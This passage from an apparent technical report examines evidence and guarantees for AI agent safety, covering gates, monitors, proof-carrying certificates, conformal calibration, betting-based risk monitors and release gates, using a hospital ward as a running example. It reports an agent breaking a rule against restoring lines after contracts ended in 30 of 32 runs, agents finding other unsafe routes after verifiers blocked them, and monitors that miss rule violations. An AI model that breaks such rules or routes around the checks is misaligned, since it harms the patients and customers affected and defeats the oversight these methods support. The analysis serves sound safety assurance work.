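The rule against restoring a line after its contract has ended applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. Huang replayed those 30 attempts through a gate, which refused them all. The gate flagged no new runs, but it changed what Huang could claim about the rule.

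| Obligation | System | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the 20 rules | No gate | Established for these 456 runs only |
| The other 13 rules, including the one on ended contracts | No gate | Addressed, not established: the agent broke each at least once |
| Never restore a line after the record shows an ended contract | Gate | Established exactly, if every call goes through the gate and the gate keeps the history |
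| The other 19 rules | Gate | Addressed, but without evidence |
| A limit on how often the agent breaks any rule in real use | Either | Unaddressed |
| Never restore a line whose contract has actually ended | Either | Unaddressed: no method observes the true contract |

There is no evidence about the other 19 rules on the gated system because Huang didn't let the agent continue after a refusal. An agent that is refused may try another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues report on a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which verifiers blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study and may not hold elsewhere.

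### Counting the same evidence twice

One of the seven unbroken rules allows at most one tool call per message, and it applied in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the zero-failure upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.66% at 95% confidence. But an agent that follows the rule once on a task will probably follow it again on the same task, so the four runs of each task aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Huang counts the 114 tasks instead, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

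Even the 2.6% bound is valid only if somebody chose this rule before seeing the results. If they picked it from the 20 rules because the agent never broke it, δ should be 0.25% for each rule instead of 5%, which raises the bound to 5.1%. Either bound applies only to customers whose problems resemble the benchmark's tasks.

Two methods can also duplicate each other's evidence. Huang trained the monitor on the outcome check's labels, so a mistake in those labels can appear in both results. The two methods flagged 161 of the same runs, when chance would have produced only about 93 matches, but Huang still counts them as one piece of evidence.

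The same could happen on the ward if one pharmacist's labels were used to train the confidence score, calibrate the filter and test the verifier. Agreement among the three would be weak evidence that the labels are right. The union-bound sum is valid even if the results are dependent, but it still relies on the labels being right.

### Good outcomes and broken rules

Hospitals often measure outcomes, such as whether patients received a safe dose. Huang proves that such a measurement alone can't establish an upper limit on how often an agent breaks a rule.

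Let *V* be the event that the agent breaks the rule, *F* the event of a bad outcome, and *B* the event that the agent breaks the rule but the outcome is good. Every violation ends either badly or well, so

Pr(*V*) ≤ Pr(*F*) + Pr(*B*).

A bound on Pr(*F*) does not bound Pr(*B*). In the extreme case, an agent never checks for allergies but none of its patients has one, so bad outcomes occur in 0% of cases and violations in 100%. To bound Pr(*B*), the hospital has to measure the violation rate or give a reason why it must be small.

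*B* was large in the telecom runs. The agent broke at least one of the 19 rules in 338 runs, and 160 of these, or 35% of all runs, passed the outcome check. A better predictor of outcomes wouldn't have helped. The monitor trained on outcomes flagged 161 of the 231 bad outcomes but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang retrained it on those restorations, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

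### Does safety require three layers?

Another way to combine evidence is to divide a system into layers with assume-guarantee contracts. Each layer guarantees a result if its assumption holds, and the layer before it must make that assumption true. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents can't be safe without three such layers.

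Their example is a care-home robot that visits three residents and brings them water if they need it. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in its present surroundings, and would block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls speed, force and distance while the robot moves. The argument has five steps:

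1. Safe operation requires an acceptable plan, suitable surroundings and safe movement.
2. The facts that settle these become available at different times: before the robot observes anything, after it senses its surroundings, and while it moves.
3. A safe system must therefore approve the plan before execution using only the facts available before any observation, approve the surroundings after sensing them, and control movement as it happens.
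4. A design with fewer than three independently certified stages either violates one of these requirements or contains the three stages hidden inside a component.
5. Three layers are therefore necessary.

The second step is plausible and fits Huang's result about information, but the third goes further than the second supports. A robot can usually look around before it carries out a plan, so one program could read the plan and the sensor data together and approve both before the robot moves. Having more information doesn't make the program worse at judging the plan. Bensalem and colleagues object that an unauthorised plan might already have started by then, but sensing doesn't always require starting the plan. Their objection holds when observation itself needs permission, such as using a camera in a bathroom.

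In the fourth step, Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that makes all three checks correctly as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries, so no single-component design could be a counterexample. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a safe robot needs all three kinds of check, each made when the necessary facts are available. It doesn't show that three separately certified layers must make them. The title also refers to language-model agents in general, but the ward's assistant has no moving parts and needs no control of speed or force.

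The case for visible boundaries is better as practical advice. They let auditors test each layer separately and see which one needs work. The probability that all three succeed is exactly

Pr(plan) × Pr(surroundings, given a good plan) × Pr(movement, given both).

Multiplying illustrative rates of 95%, 94% and 96% gives 85.7%. But a developer who only wants to bound the overall failure rate can count unsafe runs of the whole robot, whatever its internal structure.

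One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. In its example, the layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of cases, so the union bound guarantees safety in at least 77%. Bensalem and colleagues then add back the overlap of every pair, 2% each, and present 83% as a lower bound. Li shows that this correction is invalid for three or more stages. Here the supposed lower bound is higher than the exact value of 82.6% that they calculate from the same figures. Adding back only two overlaps gives a valid bound of 81%. The 85.7% doesn't match these figures either, because a 2% overlap implies that the operational layer succeeds in 91.6% of cases with a good plan, not 94%.

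### Automating the ledger

If a system's documents and models keep changing, a ledger that people update by hand would soon be out of date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes software to maintain the evidence. Its Composable Assurance Framework stores each safety claim as a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the file or model tested, so the software can detect if it changes.

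The framework has three kinds of rule for deriving new records from old ones. Propagation rules update a claim when a component changes, and aggregation rules combine claims when components are joined. Dependency rules make one claim conditional on another. For example, a score for finding the right documents counts only if the model's training finished properly. Before each release, software checks the records against a safety policy and blocks the release if they violate it.

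Zhao's case study follows a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 95%, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. A propagation rule calculates the new value:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92.

After release, the share of answers with factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software does both.

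All these numbers are assumptions. The case study shows how records can trigger actions, but it doesn't test whether the rules produce correct values. The 92% accuracy applies to a document picked at random, which isn't how users pick them. If 60% of questions concern the new documents, the relevant accuracy is 86%.

The aggregation rule in another of Zhao's examples could be unsafe. Two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and the rule assigns the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. If the system is right only when both models are right, the union bound guarantees a score of only 0.4, because the models may fail on different inputs.

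The records also have no δ. The 5% comes from 50 errors in a sample of 1,000 answers, which is compatible with a true rate between 3.7% and 6.5%. The alert was justified, but the true rate could be below the 4% that triggers a return to the old version. If the original 2% came from a sample of the same size, the true rate then could have been as high as 3.1%, which is over the alert limit. Zhao suggests storing confidence intervals in a later version. To add bounds safely, the software would also need to record which system and which kinds of request each bound covers.

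## Certificates attached to each answer

Zhao's records describe a system and its components, but a doctor reading a single reply may want a record of what software checked in that reply. George Koomullil proposes such a record, the Universal Assurance Card, in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (May 2026). It would combine logical checks, calibration figures and the conditions under which they apply, so that another program could decide whether to use an answer without reading it.

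The proposal builds on proof-carrying code and on the independently checkable certificates described in NASA's *Third International Workshop on Proof-Carrying Code and Software Certification* (2009). In *Assurance Cases for Proofs as Evidence*, Chaki, Gurfinkel and colleagues add that somebody must still argue that the proof corresponds to the program's actual behaviour. That argument is harder to make for a language model, because nobody has a formal description of a truthful answer. Koomullil therefore leaves the model unverified and checks the calculations around it.

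### The trust boundary

The design divides the software into two layers. The lower layer contains the language model and every other component that depends on a learned or human judgement, such as the one that splits an answer into claims. The upper layer performs ordinary calculations on their outputs, such as comparing a score with a threshold. Each calculation comes with a proof in Lean, which Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, can re-check. Koomullil first used this design for patent searches, in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026).

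Suppose a model compares the claim "280 mg is within the limit" with the formulary and gives it a support score of 0.92. Lean can prove that 0.92 is above a threshold of 0.70, but not that the formulary supports the claim.

Lean's kernel must accept a certificate's proof, and the proof may use only Lean's standard axioms and the assumptions that the certificate declares. The second requirement is necessary because programmers can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the kernel then accepts any statement. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, so an auditor can find such gaps.

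| Type of assumption | Example | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own axioms | Three standard rules of its logic | No, they are the starting point |
| Unfinished mathematics | Hoeffding's bound | Yes, once somebody adds it to Lean's library in the right form |
| Cryptography | Nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint | Koomullil expects so |
| Learned or human judgement | A model correctly judges whether a passage supports a claim | No |

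The expectation about cryptography is too optimistic. Describing a fingerprinting method in Lean doesn't prove that it resists attack, and nobody has proved this for the method Koomullil uses.

The code depends on five judgements of the last type: that paraphrases keep the original meaning, that support scores are correct, that the list of claims represents the whole answer, that confidence in each reasoning step isn't too high, and that repeated samples are independent. Koomullil asks for test evidence on each one and would repeat the support-score tests every month. Without this evidence, the system isn't auditable even if every Lean check passes.

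An auditor can re-check a certificate without the model or its prompt, typically in less than a tenth of a second. Producing certificates costs more, and Koomullil roughly estimates the cost at 5 to 20 times that of an ordinary answer in the most demanding configurations.

### From claims to a partial answer

The system splits an answer into claims and gives each one a weight for its importance. A model then scores how strongly the source documents support each claim and how strongly they contradict it. Two thresholds turn these scores into four labels:

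| | Low contradiction score | High contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| High support score | Supported | Contested |
| Low support score | Unknown | Contradicted |

The gate releases the answer only if enough of its weight is supported and the contradicted and contested claims together stay within a limit.

Koomullil illustrates this with invented numbers. A doctor asks whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function can take a certain type of blood thinner. The answer contains 12 claims, and three guidelines support its choice of apixaban. But according to one claim, the patient's creatinine clearance of 22 ml per minute is within the drug's range. The label in the example requires at least 25 for the standard dose. The contradicted claim carries 8% of the weight, above the 5% limit, so the gate blocks the answer. A check that measured only support would have given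 the answer 92% and might have let it through.

The system looks for the "maximal certifiable residue", the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule, rather than withholding the whole answer. Here it drops the false claim and keeps the other 11. However, the resulting text that Koomullil shows also warns that the standard dose is outside the label and recommends a lower dose or a different drug. The original answer called the clearance acceptable, so it probably didn't contain that warning. Deleting claims can't produce new ones, so some other step must have written the warning and recommendation, which are the most useful part of the reply, and the certificate for the residue doesn't cover them.

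The claims left after filtering can also mislead. In a smaller example, an answer contains a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up date. The sources contradict the allergy claim, so the system removes it and the drug recommendation that depends on it. It also removes the follow-up date, which the sources don't support. The reader receives the diagnosis and the dose frequency but not the name of the drug.

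A rule that keeps the frequency only if it also keeps the drug would prevent this, but it doesn't fit the published certificate format, which requires every subset of an acceptable set of claims to be acceptable too. Under the new rule, the drug and the frequency would be acceptable together, but the frequency alone would not. The filter from Rubin-Toles and colleagues avoids the problem by also deleting every claim that depends on a deleted one.

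Actions have their own check, made up of a precondition that must hold before the action runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. In the kidney case, an order for apixaban at the standard dose requires a clearance of at least 25, so the gate refuses the order. The certificate also links each action to the state left by the previous one, which allows rules such as "delete at most five files". The Lean proofs for this part use no axioms, but engineers still write the preconditions, and the proofs don't show that 25 is the right number.

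### The Universal Assurance Card

The card would collect the results in about 30 fields. For the kidney case, Koomullil fills in most of them:

| Group | Contents in the kidney case |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Residue, 92% |
| Evidence | 92% of the weight supported, 8% contradicted |
| Stability | None of 50 paraphrases of the question changed the result |
| Calibration | A gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy |
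| Scope and freshness | Patient's chart less than 30 days old, sources less than 90 days old, card expires after 24 hours |
| Safety | The order's precondition failed |
| Residue | The claim about the clearance, with the reason for dropping it |
| Origin and audit | Digital fingerprints of the model, prompt, sources and underlying certificates; no human signature |

There are four verdicts. "Certified" means every required check passed. "Partial" means some less important checks are missing, and the card lists them. "Residue" means the system released only part of the answer. "Abstain" means it released nothing, and the card gives the reasons.

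A separate acceptance policy determines what to do with a card. Koomullil suggests these starting points:

| Use | Minimum supported weight | Maximum contradicted weight | Failed precondition allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| Questions within a company | 70% | 10% | Yes |
| Legal research | 90% | 2% | Yes |
| Clinical decisions | 95% | 1% | No |
| Actions by an agent | 95% | 0% | No |

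The kidney card fails the clinical policy on all three counts. In Koomullil's account, the policy still accepts the partial answer once a clinician signs it. None of the 11 fields in the published policy sketch covers partial answers or signatures, so a hospital would have to write that rule itself.

A card could pass as "certified" even if the sources neither support nor contradict any of the answer. The consistency check confirms that the verdict fits certain fields on the card, but it doesn't take into account the weight of unknown claims. Koomullil deliberately left that weight out because the underlying certificates and the policy are supposed to catch such cases, but a program that reads only the verdict would miss them.

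Koomullil marks each part of the framework as "compiled", meaning that Lean has checked it, or "specified", meaning that it exists only as a description. The four labels, the gate, the residue and the checks on actions are compiled. So is a proof that small changes to the input don't alter the result of two consecutive processing steps. The version of that proof for longer chains, conformal prediction and the card are only specified. The compiled code covers 22 types of certificate, and 17 of its 46 audited definitions and theorems use no axioms.

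### What the pilots tested

Nobody has tried the complete card on real questions. Koomullil tested the three main types of certificate separately, using AI models from 2025.

The first pilot used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers. GPT-5 then altered one claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it, and a panel of three models confirmed that 264 of them now contradicted the sources. Another 203 answers stayed unaltered.

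| Method | Altered answers blocked, of 264 | Unaltered answers blocked, of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels, at least 50% supported | 264 (100%) | 13 (6.4%) |
| Four labels, at least 90% or 95% supported | 264 (100%) | 46 (22.7%) |
| Similarity between answer and sources | 264 (100%) | 54 (26.6%) |
| Contradiction scores alone | 258 (97.7%) | 9 (4.4%) |
| Agreement among five samples | 77 (29.2%) | 53 (26.1%) |

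The 6.4% is the best result from 11 support thresholds, all tried on the same answers. At the 95% that Koomullil suggests for clinical use, the gate would block more than a fifth of the unaltered answers and lose most of its lead over the similarity method. Contradiction scores alone do almost as well as the full method at its best threshold. Adding the support requirement catches six more altered answers and wrongly blocks four more unaltered ones.

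The evidence for the perfect catch rate is also partly circular, because GPT-5 altered the answers, was part of the panel that decided which alterations counted, and supplied the scores for the gate. The pilot therefore can't show how well the gate catches contradictions that GPT-5 misses.

Koomullil wrote down six hypotheses in advance but changed three of them after earlier runs. One predicted that the similarity method would catch at most 30% of contradictions, but it could catch all of them. Another required a lead of 60 percentage points, which turned out to be mathematically impossible. The replacements are reasonable questions, and Koomullil documents the changes. But all six hypotheses passed in the final run partly because earlier results had shaped them, so this is weaker evidence than an ordinary advance prediction. Koomullil is also affiliated with a company, and commercial users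 of the code need a separate licence from the author. A trial by people with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

The second pilot examined the search for source documents. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. Rewording a question should ideally change its numbers less than changing its meaning does. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 versions with a different meaning. Koomullil checked whether every paraphrase stayed closer to the original than every changed version. This held for 30% of the questions with one encoder and 20% with another, far below the targets of 80% and 60%. A long paraphrase was often further from the original than a short question with "not" added.

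With 64 passages of around 110 tokens, the condition held for 100% and 98%. In 63% to 73% of cases, a paraphrase still changed the ten documents retrieved. Questions on a ward are usually short. Changes to a single detail, such as a number, were the hardest to distinguish from paraphrases, a problem Koomullil warns about for drug doses.

The stability figure on the kidney card has a related weakness. According to the card, the result stays the same as long as the question moves by less than 0.06. But the 50 paraphrases in the example move it by up to 0.118, so the guarantee doesn't cover them all. None of them changed the result in testing, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

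In the third pilot, an agent managed files in a test environment. Koomullil had planned to trick it with malicious instructions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs. The target was to block 95% of these actions. The precondition check blocked 12 (67%), and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%).

The six failures came from the rules, not the proofs. Five were deletions within the permitted limit, and the sixth moved a recent file in a task whose rules for moving files didn't mention age. All six harmless deletions and similar changes were allowed, but with so few cases, the rate of wrongly blocked actions could be as high as 46%.

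### One answer and many answers

The contradicted claim and the failed precondition on the kidney card concern that answer, while the calibration gap is measured on earlier answers with known results. It is the largest difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of those answers, so every card would show the same 0.03 until somebody repeats the test.

Coverage works the same way. Suppose a procedure with 95% coverage answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. If each card displays "95%", the number appears on the 50 wrong answers as well as the 950 right ones, so it can't help a doctor tell them apart. It doesn't mean that the answer on the card has a 95% chance of being right, though that is the natural way to read it.

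Specialists make this mistake too. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, cite applied papers that present ordinary conformal prediction as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. They compare this with the familiar mistake of applying a confidence interval's 95% to the one interval calculated. Printing the percentage next to a single answer would encourage the same error. The average can also hide poor results for groups such as the dialysis patients, a weakness that *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) tries to reduce.

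Lean could confirm that a threshold is correct for the recorded scores, but not that today's question resembles the calibration questions. The card's scope conditions can reject an outdated chart, but no check on a single question can establish exchangeability, because it is a property of all the cases together.

To interpret a percentage, readers also need the target, the number of calibration cases and the definition of success, but the proposed card has no fields for these. Its two calibration fields hold only the gap and the size of the conformal prediction set. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) show why the number of cases matters in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They calibrated a classifier of tissue images many times with a 90% target. With only 10 calibration images, true coverage was below 85% in 19% of the attempts.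 With 200 images the problem disappeared, but a card showing "90%" would look the same in both cases.

Some guarantees define success to include abstention, so the error rate among released answers can be higher than the card suggests. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) offers such a guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among accepted answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the average loss among accepted answers "selective risk".

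The acceptance policy filters the answers again, and the errors might be concentrated among those it accepts. The hospital would therefore have to measure the error rate among the accepted answers.

Koomullil avoids some of these problems by not reducing the card to a single confidence score. Koomullil also conjectures, without proof, that no system can show that its own confidence is well calibrated without labelled data or an outside assumption. A card could still include a statistical result if the wording made clear what the result describes. Suppose pharmacists on the ward check 1,000 randomly chosen answers that passed the policy in May and find 30 wrong. Each card could then include the entry "Of 1,000 accepted answers checked in May, 30 were wrong. This is a result for the system, not for this answer." The risk bound, at most 4.1% with 95% confidence, could go in a separate system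 record linked from each card.

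## Whether the guarantees survive changes after deployment

A card entry such as "Of 1,000 accepted answers checked in May, 30 were wrong" describes the assistant that the ward used in May. By September, the hospital may have installed a new model, opened the assistant to another ward and received a new edition of the formulary. Someone may also have started trying to trick the assistant. These changes undermine different parts of the evidence.

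| Change | Gate on orders | Calibrated threshold for replies | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Stands | Lapses | Claims based on the old model's results lapse |
| New users | Stands where the rules cover their patients | Lapses | Covers only the original setting |
| Edited rule book | Lapses until somebody updates the formulas | Lapses if the edit changes any correct answers | "The rules are right" lapses |
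| Adversary | Stands if the attacker can't change the rules or the record | Lapses | Stands only if it covers attacks |

The gate still works with a new model because it checks the dose in the order, whichever model wrote the order. The verifier for replies is less robust, since it relies on a language model to translate each claim. If the hospital replaces the translating model, it has to measure the translation errors again. The threshold of 0.85 for replies is no longer valid once the model that writes them changes, because it depends on the old model's scores. If the new model made half as many false claims but gave almost all its claims a score above 0.9, the filter would let nearly every false claim through.

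On a children's ward, the gate blocks an order for a five-year-old because it has no rule for that age. The reply filter has no such safeguard and applies the old threshold to questions unlike those in the calibration set. The screen shows no warning that the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

Changing the rule book weakens the gate most. If the new edition halves the limit to 2.5 mg per kilogram, the 60 kg patient's limit falls to 150 mg, but a gate that uses the old formula still accepts 280 mg. Some of the pharmacists' labels also become wrong. For example, they labelled the claim that 280 mg is within the limit "true", and it is now false. The hospital can keep the labels that the change doesn't affect and redo the rest.

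The filter's guarantee is an average over ordinary questions, so it doesn't apply when an adversary searches for questions that get false claims past the filter. The gate still blocks an order for 320 mg, no matter how someone persuaded the assistant to draft it. But an attacker who can edit the patient's record can raise the dose limit by increasing the recorded weight.

### Thresholds that adapt

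Kotte tested what happens when a developer keeps the old threshold for releasing answers after the data changes. Models calibrated on news articles had to find names in social media posts or Wikipedia text, and models calibrated on trivia had to answer questions typed into Google. The target was for at most 10% of the released answers to be wrong. The old thresholds missed this target in 14 of 16 runs, and the other two runs released almost no answers. In every run, at least 40% of the model's answers on the new data were wrong before any were withheld. Meeting the target would therefore have required withholding at least a third of the answers, even with a score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

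Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, moves the threshold after every case. For a system that releases answers scoring at or above a threshold λ, the rule is

new λ = old λ + γ(loss − α).

The loss is 1 when the system releases a wrong answer, and 0 when it releases a right answer or withholds its answer. The step size γ sets how fast the threshold moves. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each released error raises the threshold by 0.009, and every other case lowers it by 0.001. The threshold therefore has no net change when one case in ten is a released error.

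This controls the long-run average loss. Over *T* cases, λ moves by γ times the difference between the total loss and α*T*. If λ stays between 0 and 1, it can move by at most 1, so the average loss differs from α by at most 1/(γ*T*). After 10,000 cases, the average loss is between 9% and 11%, regardless of the order of the cases.

But withheld answers count as correct in the average. If the assistant releases 200 of 1,000 answers and gets 100 of those wrong, the average loss is 10%, which is on target, even though half the answers doctors received were wrong. In general, the error rate among released answers settles near α divided by the share released. The average can also be on target when all 100 errors fall in the same week.

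In Kotte's experiment, adaptive thresholds also missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, at each of seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against the method, because the printed update rule appears to have the wrong sign. It lowers the threshold after an error, so the system releases more. The results suggest the code did the same. In one run on social media posts, the system released 99% of its outputs with an error rate of 53%. At that error rate, a threshold that rose after errors would have crossed its whole range in about 230 cases, and the run had nearly 1,300. Kotte also reports that when cases changed gradually, adaptation cut the misses from 15 of 25 configurations to one, but the same doubt applies. Even with the correct sign, the rule wouldn't have met the target in the 16 runs, since it allows more than 10% errors among released answers whenever it withholds some.

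Kotte's third method was a monitor with full feedback, which receives the correct answer to every question, including those it withholds. It releases an answer only if it has certified the threshold on past cases. On the same 16 runs, it never certified a threshold, so it released nothing and never broke the target. It was useful on easier tasks. With a 10% target for filling in records, it released 65% of one model's outputs without an error.

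Kotte argues that only full feedback makes such control possible. A system that learns only from released answers must release some to find out whether they are safe, and an adversary can make the first one wrong. But an adversary can do the same to a system with full feedback, because the system must decide whether to release an answer before anyone knows if it is right. Full feedback lets a hospital test a threshold without exposing doctors to the errors, but it can't guarantee that the next answer will be right if the cases can change arbitrarily.

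### Betting on the error rate

A hospital that monitors a running system needs a bound that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't stay valid under repeated checks, because a pharmacist who recalculates it every day and stops at the first good result will eventually get one by luck. Statisticians call methods that allow for repeated checks anytime-valid.

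The betting method from Kotte's certification tests, in which a gambler bets that each loss will be below α, has this property. Each answer changes the gambler's wealth as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + κ(α − loss)).

Here κ is the size of the bet. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. A short run might look like this:

| Answers | Wealth afterwards |
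|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 |
| 20 right | 2.65 |
| 1 wrong | 1.46 |
| 20 right | 3.87 |
| 1 wrong | 2.13 |
| 32 right | 10.15 |

If every answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected factor would be 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game would be fair. With a higher error rate, the gambler would lose on average. If the gambler stops on reaching ten units, average wealth still can't exceed the one unit at the start, so the gambler can reach ten in at most one game out of ten. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which says that in a fair or losing game, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting wealth is at most δ. The hospital can therefore check after every answer, and after the 74th it can reject an error rate of 10% or more at δ = 0.1.

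If the error rate changes over time, this conclusion means only that at least one of the 74 answers had less than a 10% chance of being wrong. The rate could still have risen from 1% to 15% by the end.

To detect such a rise, the gambler can bet the other way, that the loss will be above α. With κ = 1, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each right one by 0.9. If an alarm is set to go off when the wealth reaches 20 units, it has at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the error rate stays at or below 10%. If the rate is 30% from the start, the alarm typically goes off after about 25 answers. But after 200 right answers in a row, the gambler has almost no wealth left, and detecting the same rise would take about 200 more answers. To limit this delay, the hospital can restart the bets at scheduled times and divide δ among the restarts.

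*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to detect when a system exceeds its permitted error rate, with a limit on false alarms. According to the paper, the method can offer little assurance about the future because it assumes almost nothing about the next shift.

These alarms need labels, which pharmacists have to supply. Other monitors use only the scores. They rank each new score among all the earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so uneven ranks are evidence of a shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that this evidence weakens after a shift, because the new scores are added to the comparison set and later ones look typical again.

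A change in scores may also be harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an earlier rule that raises an alarm only when errors increase. It does so when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. If the upper bound on the original rate is 6% and the hospital tolerates an increase of two percentage points, the rule raises an alarm once the lower bound exceeds 8%.

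### Conformal Selective Acting

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) use bets to decide what a constantly changing model may release. In their example, a hospital updates its assistant every week, so a threshold calibrated on last week's model no longer carries a guarantee. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations.

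The method assigns a gambler to each of 15 candidate thresholds, and each gambler bets only on the answers its threshold would release. A deterministic verifier checks every answer, including withheld ones, and the result changes the wealth of the gamblers who bet on that answer. The system then uses the most permissive threshold whose gambler has won enough. Each bet depends only on earlier results, so the model can change between answers without invalidating the bets.

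Because δ has to cover all 15 thresholds, the basic version requires the gambler to reach 300 units for each threshold at δ = 10%. Under the published betting formula, a gambler who starts with one unit needs about 95 answers without a failure to get there if the target is 20%, and about 2,060 if it is 5%. In their experiments, Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by betting on calibration data before deployment.

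| Experiment | Streams of answers | Streams that exceeded the target | Answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks in medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics | 480 | 0 | 29% to 72% at the main targets |
| Five models that kept learning during the test | 100 | 0 | At least 50% |
| Sixteen hostile orderings of the questions | 160 | 0 | None in 9 of the 16 |

Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target in 15 of the 16 hostile orderings, which is better evidence of its limits than Kotte's experiment. But the nine refusals contradict the claim in Khosravi and Huo's abstract that their method keeps releasing answers in every setting. The 100 streams from learning models were made by reshuffling and extending only five recorded runs. The main medical results use targets of 20% to 30%, far above the 5% in the hospital's contract.

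The proved limit is the target plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The basic version never withdraws a threshold it has certified, so its guarantee assumes that a safe threshold stays safe. A bad model update could break that assumption. A second version discards all its certified thresholds at scheduled times and then typically needs 100 to 400 answers to certify new ones.

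All these results count only failures that the verifier can detect. If the verifier misses an overdose, the bound counts that answer as a success, and the hospital needs human labels to correct for this.

If the verifier is quick, the hospital could check each answer before releasing it and withhold every failure, which would make the measured failure rate zero without any bets. Conformal Selective Acting makes more sense when the verdict comes later, for example from a pharmacist who reviews the day's answers in the evening. Khosravi and Huo allow for such delays and for checking only a random sample, although checking one answer in ten can make certification take up to ten times as long.

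### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case connects its claims to data from the running system, so that people find out when an assumption stops being true. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls the measurements safety performance indicators. Each one has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. The ward could use these:

| Claim | Indicator | When somebody must act |
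|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Date of the latest formulary update | The formulary is newer than the formulas |
| The patient's record is right | Differences found when staff weigh patients again | More than one weight in 1,000 is badly wrong |
| Every order passes the gate | Pharmacy orders without a certificate | There is even one |
| New questions resemble the calibration set | Wealth of a gambler who bets on the scores | It reaches 20 units |

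As *CUBICS* (2026) points out, runtime monitors typically report only whether the system broke a constraint, and not how much confidence people should still have in the claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate that confidence for a car's detector of traffic cones. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes and *s* failures, these are

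*r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2),

which gives 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.1%.

If the method only added new results to these counts, one more missed cone would lower the belief by just 0.04 percentage points. Herd and colleagues therefore add an immediate penalty. While the car drives through a simulated construction site, a monitor checks in each frame whether the detector has missed too large a share of the nearby cones. Violations move part of the belief straight to disbelief, and periods without violations gradually raise the belief. The belief then responds quickly to violations, but it is no longer an ordinary probability estimate and has no δ. A hospital could use it to prompt a review but couldn't add it to its risk bounds.

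*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a single process that links proofs made before deployment, runtime monitors and later updates to the argument. Lee and colleagues warn that this is hard to do at scale because operational data can overwhelm the people who maintain the case, revising arguments automatically is computationally complex, and the tools don't yet have common standards. The ward's four indicators would be manageable if the hospital decides in advance who responds to each one and who may switch the assistant off.

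### Tests for each new version

Some changes are under the hospital's control, so it can test them before they reach the ward. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, requires each new version of an agent system to pass a fixed set of automatic tests called release gates. Developers write the tests for a feature before they build it, and every version must also pass all the earlier tests. Unlike the ward's gate, which checks a single action, release gates check a version of the software.

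The main rule is that no action runs without a single-use token from a control component. A program checks this rule in all 291 reachable states of a small model of the system. Because a faulty program might approve everything, Soni also runs it on deliberately broken models, and the release fails if the program accepts any of them. In these models, the program found a way around the control component in four steps and a reused token in five.

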